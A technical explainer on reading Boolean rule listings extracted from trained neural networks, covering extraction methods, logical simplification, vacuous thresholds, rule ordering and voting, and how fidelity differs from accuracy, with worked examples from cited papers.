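# Interpreting the meaning of Boolean rules extracted from neural networks

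## Extracted rule listings and the question of what they mean

Rule extraction techniques rewrite what a trained neural network does as a list of IF-THEN rules that a person can read. Researchers have worked on them since the late 1980s, mostly because a network can, for example, classify tumours very well without showing users how it reached a particular answer. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, uses a definition from Mark Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, which says the extracted description should be one that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

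A rule list can reproduce nearly all of a network's decisions and still be hard to understand. Readers can parse a rule such as "IF neuron 412 is above 0.37 THEN class B", but they can't tell what it means without knowing what neuron 412 represents. Working that out is a separate task from extracting the rule.

### From activations to clauses

A neural network classifier takes in numbers that describe a case, say measurements from a biopsy, and returns a class, say "malignant" or "benign". Between input and output sit one or more layers of hidden units, which researchers also call neurons or nodes. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

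activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias)

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs mostly match known answers. Usually nobody assigns a role to a hidden unit. The unit is identified by its position, such as "layer 2, unit 0", and has an activation for each input.

An activation is a number, and logic needs something true or false. A threshold makes the conversion: "unit 0 is above 0.37" is true of some inputs and false of the rest. A test of this kind is a condition, and it works in the same way on an input feature ("age is above 60") as on a hidden unit. Several conditions joined by AND form a clause, the IF part of one rule. A set of clauses joined by OR is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives this example, in which each f is a condition:

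(f₁ AND f₂ AND f₆) OR (f₃ AND f₄) OR (f₅)

An input that satisfies only f₅ makes the whole formula true, as does one that satisfies f₃ and f₄. Conditions can also be negated, as in "NOT f₄". Terminology varies between papers. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls a condition a predicate, logicians call it a literal, and many authors call the whole IF part a premise or an antecedent.

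Real listings are often slightly less strict than the textbook form. Most methods produce rules for several classes at once, so one input can satisfy rules for different classes. Designers therefore add a vote to resolve these conflicts and a default class for inputs that satisfy no rule.

### Extracting rules from outside and from inside

Extraction methods fall into two main families. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record the classes it returns and fit rules to that record, without examining the network's internals. TREPAN, a well-known pedagogical method from 1995, builds a decision tree by querying the network, and each path through the tree can be read as a clause.

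In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) also extracted rules using only the network's inputs and outputs, but searched for them differently. They trained small networks on three medical datasets, then evolved rule sets with a genetic algorithm, using 100 candidates per generation for 200 generations. The algorithm selected candidates by how often their answers matched the network's. In one experiment, they replaced the original data with random inputs drawn from within each feature's range and labeled by the network. The results were less accurate but still usable.

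In one of their comparisons, using networks trained on a diabetes dataset, a search that rewarded only agreement with the network produced rule sets averaging about 197 conditions. When the search also rewarded brevity, the average fell to about 10, and accuracy on held-out cases hardly changed (72.1% against 71.3%). The extracted list therefore depends on what the extractor rewards as well as on the network, so a network has no single list to extract.

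Decompositional methods use a network's hidden units to extract rules. The oldest versions examine one unit at a time and search for sets of incoming links whose combined weights are sure to switch the unit on. Each set becomes a rule. This search scales poorly because a unit with n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. Later methods mostly fit decision trees to recorded activations instead. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes one called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. Then, for each clause in those rules, it labels every training example by whether it satisfies the clause, and learns new rules that predict those labels from the input features. The final rules mention only input features, although hidden units guided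 their construction.

Some decompositional methods don't finish with that substitution. Geng and colleagues stop at a chosen layer and leave each condition as a test on a numbered neuron, to be explained later by whatever means suits the task. Their listing for the last layer of a network that sorts tweets by emotion has 114 clauses across four classes, and the average clause has between four and six conditions.

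A third label, eclectic, covers methods that examine the units but write rules directly from inputs to outputs. The boundaries between the labels are not sharp. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues classify Validity Interval Analysis, a 1990s method that propagates activation ranges through the network, as pedagogical. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) classify it as eclectic in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, while *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes it as "activation-aware". For a reader of rules, the label matters less than whether the conditions in the listing test inputs or hidden units.

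### A short history

El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers, date the first method to 1988 and count many more in the 1990s. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks whose layout was based on biologists' rules about DNA. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced the outside-only approach in 1994, and Andrews and colleagues named it "pedagogical" a year later. Activity then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did. In 2001, a method called CRED applied decision trees to networks with one hidden layer, and DeepRED extended it to deeper networks in 2016. Hailesilassie compared 14 algorithms that year and found that only DeepRED was aimed at deep networks. DeepRED's running time grew exponentially with depth, a problem ECLAIRE solved in 2021. By 2025,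 Geng and colleagues were extracting rules from a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with about 66 million parameters. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) studied a network trained on the board game Othello and described a way to turn decision trees for single neurons into DNFs with conditions such as "E2 is mine". Work in 2026 includes the evolved rule sets of Kodavanti and colleagues and Trieu and Son's *xDNN(ASP)*, which describes a system that keeps rules for every layer.

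### Two listings from one small network

Trieu and Son illustrate their system on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, feat_0 and feat_1, each either 0 or 1, and it learned the XOR function, which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The extracted rules on the second layer are these, with the threshold rounded:

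```
IF h_2_n_0 ≤ −0.372   THEN XOR = 0
IF h_2_n_0 > −0.372   THEN XOR = 1
```

Here h_2_n_0 is the activation of unit 0 in layer 2. The system also extracts rules that link each layer to the one before. Chaining these back to the inputs gives a second listing for the same network:

```
IF feat_0 ≤ 0 AND feat_1 ≤ 0   THEN XOR = 0
IF feat_0 > 0 AND feat_1 > 0   THEN XOR = 0
OTHERWISE                      XOR = 1
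```

A reader can use the input listing to work out the network's output for any case by hand, and can see that the output is 0 exactly when the two inputs agree. Anyone who knows XOR can confirm that this is right. The listing does not show how the network computes the output, whether it compares the inputs in one step or several, or what feat_0 measures. Renaming the features "hall switch" and "landing switch" would make the listing describe a staircase light without changing the network.

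The hidden-unit listing gives away less and, in one respect, more. A reader learns that the activation of a single unit is enough to predict the answer, which is a fact about the network's interior that the input listing lacks. But the reader cannot work out a single case without running the network, and has no means of guessing that the condition is about two inputs agreeing. The recorded activations fill in some of what is missing:

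| feat_0, feat_1 | XOR | Layer 2, unit 0 | Layer 2, unit 1 | Layer 1, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.441 | 0.606 | 0.223 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −0.231 | −0.626 | 0.746 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.977 | 0.702 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −0.372 | 0.690 | 0.923 |

The threshold of −0.372 is just the activation that one training case produced. The condition also treats the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, although unit 0's activations for them, −0.231 and 0.521, are much further apart than the two values on either side of the threshold.

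### Four questions inside the word "meaning"

Someone who asks what "h_2_n_0 ≤ −0.372" means could be asking any of four questions. The literature already separates some of them. For example, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes logical explanations and treats their human-understandable interpretation as a later step, outside its scope. Each question needs its own investigation, because answering one does not answer the others.

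A reader can work out what a clause asserts from its logic alone. Under the first rule in the hidden-unit listing, an activation at or below −0.372 is sufficient for the answer 0. In a DNF with many clauses, this condition may not be necessary, because an input that fails one clause may still reach the same class through another. A reader can understand this without knowing what the unit responds to, but doing so does not help them find out.

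**Which inputs satisfy it?** Answering this requires running the network on a set of inputs and counting those that satisfy the clause. This count is the clause's coverage, and it can change with the set of inputs. In the XOR example, the clause holds for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which make up four of the eight training rows because the training set contains the XOR table twice. Coverage also doesn't settle how to describe the clause. "The inputs agree" and "the number of ones is even" both fit all four possible cases. The two descriptions are equivalent for two input variables but not for three, so the four cases can't show which one would carry over.

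**What does the tested unit do inside the network?** This question covers what activates the unit (its trigger) and how its activity changes the output (its effect). The XOR listing is a poor guide to both. It mentions only unit 0 of the second layer, although the output also receives signals from unit 1. The table shows that the extractor could also have used unit 1, whose activation is between 0.606 and 0.690 in exactly the two cases where XOR is 0. The tree-building algorithm chose unit 0, for which one threshold is enough, but this isn't evidence that the network ignores unit 1. Finding out would require inspecting the weights or intervening on the unit and observing the output.

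A unit and a condition on that unit can also need different descriptions. Unit 1 of the first layer has low activation when both inputs are 0, medium activation when only one is 1, and high activation when both are 1, so it seems to roughly count the ones. The rules that Trieu and Son's system extracts split this activation at 0.223 and 0.746, and the resulting conditions identify the cases where neither input is 1 and where both are. Someone who named the unit after either condition would miss that its activation rises with the number of ones.

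In larger networks, it may be a mistake to expect a name for each unit. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that decompositional methods assume individual hidden units correspond to meaningful concepts, but a network may spread one concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make the same point in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* about neurons that respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. How far this applies to a given unit needs to be checked separately, because a rule that mentions the unit doesn't show it.

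**What does the condition stand for in the world?** In the staircase light example, even complete answers to the first three questions, with every weight accounted for, would not establish that feat_0 records the position of a switch rather than, say, the state of a faulty sensor next to it. Establishing that requires knowing how the data were produced. The question applies to conditions on named inputs as much as to conditions on hidden units, but a name makes it easier to overlook.

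Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules show that a hidden unit can keep its name while training changes the patterns it accepts. Their network was trained to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They built it from biologists' rules, so its hidden units already had names, and the main extracted rule reads almost like a sentence: a sequence is a promoter if Minus-35 and Minus-10 both hold. One of the original rules for Minus-10 required the exact letters TATAAT at a fixed position. After training, the extracted rules for that unit accepted several looser patterns, some of them weighted sums of partial matches. Biologists would have to test whether these patterns still mark the same biological site.

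Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that their labels depended on an assumption made by almost every extraction method, that training does not significantly shift the meaning of units. They reported that this assumption held in their trained networks, but warned that their method did not extend to "randomly-configured networks". Nearly all networks now start from random weights, so their hidden units have no inherited names.

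## What a clause says before anyone interprets it

Working through the logic of a listing before looking for names is useful because some conditions mean less than they seem to, and a few have no effect.

### How a neuron becomes a condition

Geng and colleagues extract rules from one layer of a network in four steps. They choose a threshold for each neuron, keep the neurons that best separate a class from the other classes, turn the on/off patterns of those neurons into clauses, and compress the clauses with a decision tree.

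For the first step they score each candidate threshold t by its purity:

purity(t) = (share of the class's examples with activation at or above t) + (share of all other examples with activation below t)

The score ranges from 0 to 2, but the baseline is 1. If t lies below every recorded activation, all the class's examples pass and none of the others fail, so the score is 1 + 0. A neuron unrelated to the class also scores about 1. In medical testing, the two shares added to get this score are called sensitivity and specificity.

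Suppose 100 of 400 training examples belong to the class. At its best threshold, a neuron fires (its activation reaches the threshold) on 90 of those 100 and on 30 of the other 300. Its purity is 90/100 + 270/300 = 1.8, about the average that Geng and colleagues found in the last layer of their tweet classifier. But a quarter of its firings, 30 of 120, are on examples outside the class.

When a class is rarer, the purity stays the same but the errors increase. In one of the datasets Geng and colleagues used, the rarer of two breast tumour types makes up 8.7% of cases. The table shows how a neuron with the same two shares, 90% and 90%, would perform on that type and on an even rarer class.

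| Class's share of examples | Purity | Correct firings per 1,000 examples | Wrong firings per 1,000 examples | Share of firings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 8.7% | 1.8 | 78 | 91 | 54% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

So a purity of 1.8 doesn't justify calling a neuron a detector for its class. Two neurons with that score can also behave differently. In the 400-example case, one might fire on 80 of the class's 100 examples and on nothing else, so it is always right when it fires. Another might fire on all 100 and on 60 examples from outside the class, so it is wrong more than a third of the times it fires.

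In the second step, Geng and colleagues rank the neurons by purity for each class and keep the top few (15 per class for the tweets). The formula gives high scores only to neurons that are more active for the class than for other inputs. A neuron that is reliably inactive for the class scores about 1, so the ranking leaves it out. They noticed that their final rules rarely contain negations, and inferred that the neurons work like "selective filters", responding to particular inputs rather than suppressing irrelevant ones. But a network with many suppressing neurons could produce much the same rules, because the selection step would have removed those neurons.

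### From patterns to clauses

The third step goes through the training examples of the class and records which of the selected neurons fire on each. Geng and colleagues illustrate it with four neurons, p1 to p4, and five examples. One example has the pattern 1111 (all four fire), two have 1110 and two have 1101. Each distinct pattern becomes a clause:

```
   (p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND p4)
OR (p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND NOT p4)
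OR (p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3 AND p4)
```

The listing no longer shows that 1110 was twice as common as 1111. Each clause also includes every selected neuron, even those that make no difference.

The formula is easy to simplify by hand. The first two clauses differ only in p4. If p1, p2 and p3 all fire, one of these clauses must hold whatever p4 does, so the pair merges into "p1 AND p2 AND p3". The first and third clauses differ only in p3, and merge into "p1 AND p2 AND p4". (Using the first clause twice is allowed, since repeating a clause in an OR changes nothing.) Putting the two together gives:

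p1 AND p2 AND (p3 OR p4)

The simplified rule holds when the first two neurons fire and at least one of the other two does. It has four conditions instead of twelve, and both negations are gone.

Switching p4 on can bring an input into the class but can never take one out. When p1, p2 and p3 fire, the rule holds with or without p4. When p1 and p2 fire but p3 doesn't, the rule holds only if p4 fires. "NOT p4" appears in the second of the original clauses because p4 was silent on two of the five examples, and the procedure records the state of every neuron. A reader who saw only that clause might wrongly take "NOT p4" as evidence for the class.

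Named concepts make it more tempting to interpret a clause before simplifying the formula. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) give the formula "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)", which simplifies to "nose". Someone who read only the second clause could think the rule was about animal noses. Barbiero and colleagues point to the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of simplification, and there is little reason to interpret a negation before running it.

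The data limits simplification, though. Four neurons can produce 16 patterns, and the five examples show only three. The simplified rule rejects 1100, but perhaps no training example of any class produced that pattern. If so, "p1 AND p2" would fit the data just as well, and preferring the longer rule would be a choice about inputs that don't appear in the data. Barbiero and colleagues call a table built from examples an "empirical truth table" because it can have repeated or missing rows.

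The decision tree in the fourth step can classify some inputs differently from the full DNF, which logical simplification never does. The selected neurons sometimes fire on other classes too, so an example from another class can match one of the same patterns. Geng and colleagues therefore treat the full DNF as a description of the class, and train the tree to find the conditions that distinguish it from other classes. In the tweet rules, the tree discarded most of the 15 conditions that each clause started with. If p1 and p2 fire on nearly every input of every class, they belong in the description but do little to separate the classes. Their absence from the compressed listing shows only that they don't help to distinguish the class, given the conditions already listed.

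Trees also add negations of their own. A tree that tests p3 first, and tests p4 if p3 is false, has two paths to the class, "p3" and "NOT p3 AND p4". The "NOT p3" only reflects the order of the tests, and the two paths together are equivalent to "p3 OR p4".

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Each clause of a plain DNF is sufficient for its class, but it is easy to slide from there to thinking that the conditions are also required. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, give an illustrative listing that shows the difference:

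```
IF   (age ≤ 50)
  OR (NOT smoker)
  OR (cholesterol ≤ 130 AND blood pressure ≤ 120)
THEN low heart disease risk
```

Not smoking is enough for a prediction of low risk here, even for an 80-year-old with very high cholesterol. It isn't necessary, because the prediction for a 45-year-old smoker is also low risk. No single condition in this listing is necessary for that prediction. A condition that appears in every clause is certain to be necessary, as p1 and p2 are in the simplified formula above, but no condition appears in all three clauses here.

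To find necessary conditions for the opposite answer, the reader can negate the whole listing. The rules predict high risk only when every clause fails:

age > 50 AND smoker AND (cholesterol > 130 OR blood pressure > 120)

Being over 50 and smoking are each necessary for a prediction of high risk, but neither is sufficient. This second formula contains nothing new, but many readers would find it more informative than the first, and they have to derive it from the original listing themselves.

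Overlapping clauses also make it harder to explain a single decision with a rule. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the rule a person matches explains the prediction. A 45-year-old non-smoker matches two rules. Either rule explains the answer in the sense that it is enough to produce it, but the answer doesn't depend on either one, since it would stay the same if that person took up smoking or turned 51.

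A bad translation can also make a condition look necessary when it isn't. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, train networks whose units behave like soft versions of AND and OR, so that rules can come straight from the weights. One of their AND units has five inputs, a1 to a5, with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. A negative weight means that the unit favours a false input. An older method of translation drops weights below a cut-off and keeps only the signs of the rest. The best it can do for this unit is a single clause:

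NOT a1 AND NOT a2 AND NOT a3 AND a4 AND NOT a5

According to this clause, a4 is necessary. But the unit can fire without a4, because a weight of 2 is too small to switch it off on its own. The unit's arithmetic shows that it fires only when a1 and a5 are false and at least two of the three weaker conditions (NOT a2, NOT a3, a4) hold. DNF can only express "at least two of three" by listing the pairs, so the accurate translation that Baugh and colleagues derive has three clauses with four conditions each. These look like three separate reasons, although a person would state the rule in one sentence.

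The difference can be large. On a mushroom dataset, the older translation's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.316 lower than the network's, while the newer translation's was 0.029 lower.

### Conditions that exclude nobody

Logic alone can't reveal whether a condition ever makes a difference. Baugh and colleagues print a set of rules from a network trained on a small breast cancer dataset. With the thresholds rounded and written into the clauses, the rules are:

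```
IF feature_0 > −269.8 AND NOT feature_0 > 186.8 AND NOT feature_1 > 58.69  THEN target
IF feature_2 > 197.3 AND feature_3 > −13.1                                 THEN target
IF feature_0 > −269.8 AND NOT feature_1 > 58.69 AND feature_7 > 4.72       THEN target
```

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Coimbra* (2018) describes the data as body measurements and routine blood values from 64 patients and 52 healthy controls. Baugh and colleagues identify the features only by number, without units, and don't say whether they rescaled the values before training. Some of the conditions can still be worked out without this information.

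Measurements of this kind are never negative, so a raw value of feature_0 is always above −269.8. The other likely possibility is that the values were standardised, which means subtracting the feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of 116 people no standardised value can be further than about 11 from zero, so again everyone is above −269.8. The same reasoning disposes of "feature_3 > −13.1". The remaining conditions depend on what the features are:

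| Condition | If the values are raw | If the values are standardised |
|---|---|---|
| feature_0 > −269.8 | true of everyone | true of everyone |
| NOT feature_0 > 186.8 | true of everyone if feature_0 is age in years | true of everyone |
| NOT feature_1 > 58.69 | true of nearly anyone if feature_1 is body mass index | true of everyone |
| feature_2 > 197.3 | depends on the feature | false of everyone |
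| feature_3 > −13.1 | true of everyone | true of everyone |
| feature_7 > 4.72 | depends on the feature | false of nearly everyone |

If the values are standardised, the first clause holds for every person in the dataset, and the listing amounts to "always predict the target class". The result is almost the same if the values are raw and the first two features are age and body mass index, since nobody is 187 years old and obesity begins at an index of 30. If feature_0 is a blood value that runs into the hundreds, "NOT feature_0 > 186.8" is a real upper limit and the clause has some content. A reader can't tell from the listing which case applies, and anyone who explains the medical significance of 186.8 without knowing may be interpreting a threshold that nobody exceeds.

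A reader might not be able to tell from the scores that a rule calls everyone a patient. Assuming that the target class is cancer, such a rule is right about 64 of the 116 people and wrong about 52, for an F1 score of 0.71. The networks that Baugh and colleagues trained on this dataset averaged 0.718, and the rules extracted from them averaged 0.765.

The way the network learns its thresholds probably explains the strange numbers. Each condition starts as a soft condition, tanh((x − t)/T), where x is the feature, t is the threshold and T is a number between 0.1 and 1 that controls how sharp the switch is. The tanh curve flattens at −1 and 1. Once t is far from every value of x, the output is practically the same for everyone and moving t a little has almost no effect, so training can't move t back.

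Automatic tidying often misses conditions like these because it compares conditions with each other, not with the data. Baugh and colleagues remove a rule if another rule uses only a subset of its conditions, but no rule in the listing above does. Kodavanti and colleagues' search discards contradictions such as "age < 20 AND age > 30" and redundancies such as "age < 20 AND age < 15", but it wouldn't catch "age > −269.8". Counting how many inputs in the data satisfy each condition would find such conditions. A condition that holds for all of the inputs, or for none, doesn't distinguish between them.

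A clause can also contain a condition that nobody satisfies. One clause in Baugh and colleagues' listing for a diabetes dataset requires feature_0 to be −33.5 or lower. If that feature can't be negative, the clause never fires, so any interpretation of what it captures describes no one.

### Order, votes and default rules

So far we have assumed that the clauses form a plain OR, so their order doesn't matter. Many listings look like a plain OR but run differently. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes the system for evolving rule sets that Kodavanti and colleagues later adapted to neural networks. In some applications, the system acts on the first rule whose IF part holds. In others, it considers all the rules that hold and picks an answer using each rule's coefficient.

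One of their listings uses the first method. It has 17 rules, which predict whether the blood pressure of a patient in intensive care will be low, normal or high during the next half hour. Five of them are enough to show the effect of order. "Mean" is the latest average pressure in mmHg:

```
 3. IF mean < 72.75                                        THEN low
 6. IF mean < 97.53                                        THEN normal
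10. IF standard deviation < 10.76                          THEN high
12. IF mean < 72.75 AND earlier standard deviation > 0.01  THEN low
17. OTHERWISE                                              normal
```

Read alone, rule 6 predicts normal pressure for a patient with a mean of 60. In the listing, it never applies to such a patient, because rule 3 (or occasionally rule 1 or 2) applies first. The full IF part of rule 6 is "mean below 97.53, and none of rules 1 to 5 holds". Rule 12 can never apply, because rule 3 covers every patient who would satisfy it. Two more of the 17 rules can never apply for the same reason.

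Rule 10 is the most misleading. It applies only to people whose pressure is already high, because every patient with a mean below 97.53 has left the list by rule 6. Read alone, it seems to mean that steady pressure leads to high pressure, and a reader could probably think of a physiological reason. Most of the case for "high" comes from the patient not meeting rule 6, which isn't stated in rule 10. The default at the end has the same hidden condition, so it predicts normal pressure only for patients with a mean of 97.53 or more.

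Voting changes the meaning in another way. In the version Kodavanti and colleagues describe, every rule whose IF part holds proposes a class with its coefficient, the system adds up the coefficients for each class, and the class with the highest total wins. Suppose one rule proposes class A with 0.5 and two rules propose class B with 0.3 each. B wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the system used the highest single coefficient instead of the total, A would win. If the two rules for B were identical, deleting one would be harmless in a plain OR, but it would make A win when coefficients are added.

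Under voting, a clause that holds therefore no longer guarantees its answer. Shahrzad and colleagues evolved a rule set for heart failure patients that selects one of two interventions, labelled "ejection fraction" and "serum creatinine". One rule for serum creatinine held for 97 of 300 patients, but its coefficient is only 0.04. The only other rule for serum creatinine, apart from the default, has a coefficient of 0.03, while every rule for ejection fraction has at least 0.21. Even added together, the two creatinine coefficients are smaller than that of any ejection fraction rule, so these two rules can affect the outcome only when no ejection fraction rule holds.

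Shahrzad and colleagues also pruned this list. They counted how often each rule's IF part was true across 300 patients and removed the rules for which it never was, which cut the list from 47 rules to 29. On average, about four rules hold for a given patient. The researchers call the short list functionally equivalent to the long one, which is true for those 300 patients, but a new patient could satisfy one of the deleted rules.

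Default rules deserve as much attention as the rest, because they can carry half of the content while stating none of it. Shahrzad and colleagues evolved two tiny listings for a standard control problem, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it:

```
IF 0.11 × velocity³ < 0.87 × angle  THEN left     OTHERWISE right
IF 0.16 × velocity³ > 0.89 × angle  THEN right    OTHERWISE left
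```

The two rules express nearly the same policy with slightly different numbers, even though the first seems to explain when to go left and the second when to go right. Chance in the search determined which action got a rule and which became the default.

In classification, Kodavanti and colleagues' default usually gives the most common class, and the other rules pick out exceptions. This is efficient, but an input unlike anything in the training data tends to match only the default and so get the most common class. The same happens in a plain DNF, where the negative class is whatever satisfies no clause. The DNF contains no description of that class to interpret, and the inputs in it may have nothing in common.

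### What on/off values throw away

A clause also lacks information discarded in the first step, when a threshold replaces each activation with true or false. Barbiero and colleagues show this with two samples, each described by two concept scores between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the samples (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1), so no rule built from the thresholded values can distinguish them, and both get the same explanation. A threshold can also separate values that are close together, as it did for unit 0 of the XOR network.

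A network works with the full numbers, so it can give the two colliding samples different outputs. The truth table would then contain the row (0, 1) twice with contradictory outputs, and any rule built on those codes would get one of them wrong. Barbiero and colleagues note that splitting a concept into several finer ones can avoid such collisions. Learning several thresholds per feature, as Baugh and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Both approaches add conditions to the listing, which makes it longer and less readable.

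Rounding can change the answer even when every intermediate truth value stays the same. Baugh and colleagues describe two soft AND units that feed a soft OR unit, on a scale where −1 stands for false and 1 for true. For one input, the AND units output −0.52 and 0.54, which count as false and true, and the OR unit outputs 0.17, which counts as true. A Boolean listing has to replace −0.52 with −1 and 0.54 with 1. With those values, the same OR unit outputs −0.70, which counts as false. The first AND unit has a much larger weight than the second (3.43 against 1.28), and the original output depended on the first unit being only moderately false.

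## Whether the rules describe the network

A reader who has worked through the rules can tell what they predict for any case, but the network may predict something else. Researchers usually report how often the rules and the network agree, a measure called fidelity.

### What fidelity measures

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, define it in the usual way:

fidelity = (inputs on which the rules and the network give the same class) / (all inputs tested)

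Accuracy compares the rules' answers with the true labels instead. The two figures limit each other, but neither determines the other. Suppose the network is right on a share a of the inputs and the rules are right on a share b. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more than (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. If one is right more often than the other, they must disagree at least as often as the difference. Together these give:

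a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Similar accuracies don't show that rules mirror a network. If a network and its rules are both 90% accurate, the rules' fidelity could be anything from 80% to 100%. Trieu and Son argue, correctly, that rules which closely mirror a network should be about as accurate as the network, but the reverse doesn't follow. One of their networks is 96.3% accurate and its rules are 94% accurate, so the rules' fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%.

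Fidelity also compares only the final answers. Suppose a network classifies tumours by the size of their cell nuclei. For circular nuclei, "radius above 15" and "area above 707" pick out the same cases, so rules based on either would have the same fidelity, whichever measurement the network uses. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) use "alignment" to mean that the rules depend on the same variables as the network. They point out that earlier methods don't guarantee alignment, even those that examine hidden units. Testing it directly requires intervening inside the network.

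### Rules that predict better than the network

Some of the rule sets that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved were more accurate than the network. For each of three clinical datasets (breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes), they set aside the patients with extreme measurements and trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on the remaining 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. They averaged the results over ten runs.

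With the 80% split of the breast cancer data, the network classified all the held-out ordinary patients correctly. Its answers therefore matched the true labels, so the rules' accuracy on these patients, 0.947, is also their fidelity to the network. Rule sets evolved for agreement alone had an average of 38.6 conditions. When the search also rewarded brevity, the average fell to 1.5 conditions and fidelity stayed at 0.947. The long sets might suggest that the network weighs many measurements against each other, and the short ones that it applies one or two cut-offs, but fidelity gives no reason to prefer either account.

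On the patients with extreme measurements, the longer rule sets were right 90.9% of the time and the network 75.9%. Even if the rules were right whenever the network was, they were also right on another 15% of these patients that the network got wrong. The two therefore disagreed on at least 15% of these patients, and by the formula above they could have disagreed on up to 33%.

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles that extrapolate better than the network does. If so, the rules may be the better diagnostic tool. But they describe the network less accurately where they predict better than it does, so a doctor who used them to find out how the network treats unusual patients would be misled in at least 15 cases out of 100. The rules also don't always predict better. With the 95% split of the same data, the network scored 0.987 on the unusual patients and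 the rules scored 0.933.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the researchers test. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules from random inputs instead of real patients, accuracy on the unusual patients in the 80% split fell from 0.909 to 0.867. They think the network's boundaries are inaccurate where training data were sparse, and that random inputs make the rules copy those inaccuracies. If so, the less accurate rules might be more faithful to the network, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell.

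A high overall figure can also hide poor agreement on the cases where the network is wrong, which matter most to anyone trying to debug it. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured this for decision trees built by a simplified version of TREPAN:

| Dataset | Fidelity on all test cases | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Contraception | 0.936 | 0.904 |
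| Nursery admissions | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| Cars | 0.951 | 0.385 |

With only two classes, agreeing with the network on an error means making the same error. On the cars data, the tree usually gave the right answer when the network was wrong, so it couldn't explain the network's mistakes. The network probably made very few errors there, since 0.385 is 5/13 rounded. The income figures are based on many more errors, and the drop is smaller but still clear.

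### Similar fidelity, very different listings

Geng and colleagues compared their method with three others on four datasets. C5.0 is a standard decision tree algorithm, which they fitted directly to the network's answers. The others are ECLAIRE and CGXplain, which both work through the hidden layers. Each cell gives the fidelity and the number of clauses, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
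|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0%, 1 | 91.4%, 87.0 | 92.4%, 3.6 | 90.3%, 10.8 |
| Breast cancer, hormone receptor status | 89.3%, 21.8 | 94.7%, 48.3 | 94.7%, 5.9 | 92.7%, 5.8 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%, 12.8 | 89.4%, 30.0 | 89.1%, 5.2 | 92.0%, 3.6 |
| Gamma rays in telescope images | 85.4%, 57.8 | 87.4%, 392.2 | 91.5%, 7.4 | 90.8%, 6.0 |

On the telescope data, ECLAIRE produced about 65 times as many clauses as NeuroLogic, with slightly lower fidelity. On hormone receptor status, ECLAIRE and CGXplain had identical average fidelity, but ECLAIRE used 48 clauses and CGXplain used six. The number of clauses is therefore poor evidence of how complicated the network's decisions are.

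NeuroLogic's counts may make its rules look simpler than they are. Its clauses test hidden units, a decision tree then has to translate each unit into input features, and it isn't clear that the counts include those trees. Geng and colleagues also compare clause lengths, but that comparison is harder to use. It gives ECLAIRE an average of 1,513 conditions per clause on the telescope data, which has only ten features. A clause needs at most 20 conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The 1,513 looks like a total for the whole rule set, while NeuroLogic's 3.6 can only be an average per clause.

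The tumour type results also need a baseline. A single rule that always predicted the more common type would be right about 91.3% of the time, which is more often than any of the four methods. If the network gives the common answer about nine times in ten, that rule would also have a fidelity of about 90%, yet it would show almost nothing about how the network decides. Fidelity figures are more informative when reported with the score of the best constant answer.

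### Why one network has many good rule sets

Chance causes some of the variation between listings. Across the five runs on the telescope data, ECLAIRE's clause count varied by about 74 either way, although its fidelity varied by only about 1.2 percentage points. Geng and colleagues changed the data split, the network's starting weights and the other methods' random choices in each run, so the spread reflects differences between networks as well as between extractions.

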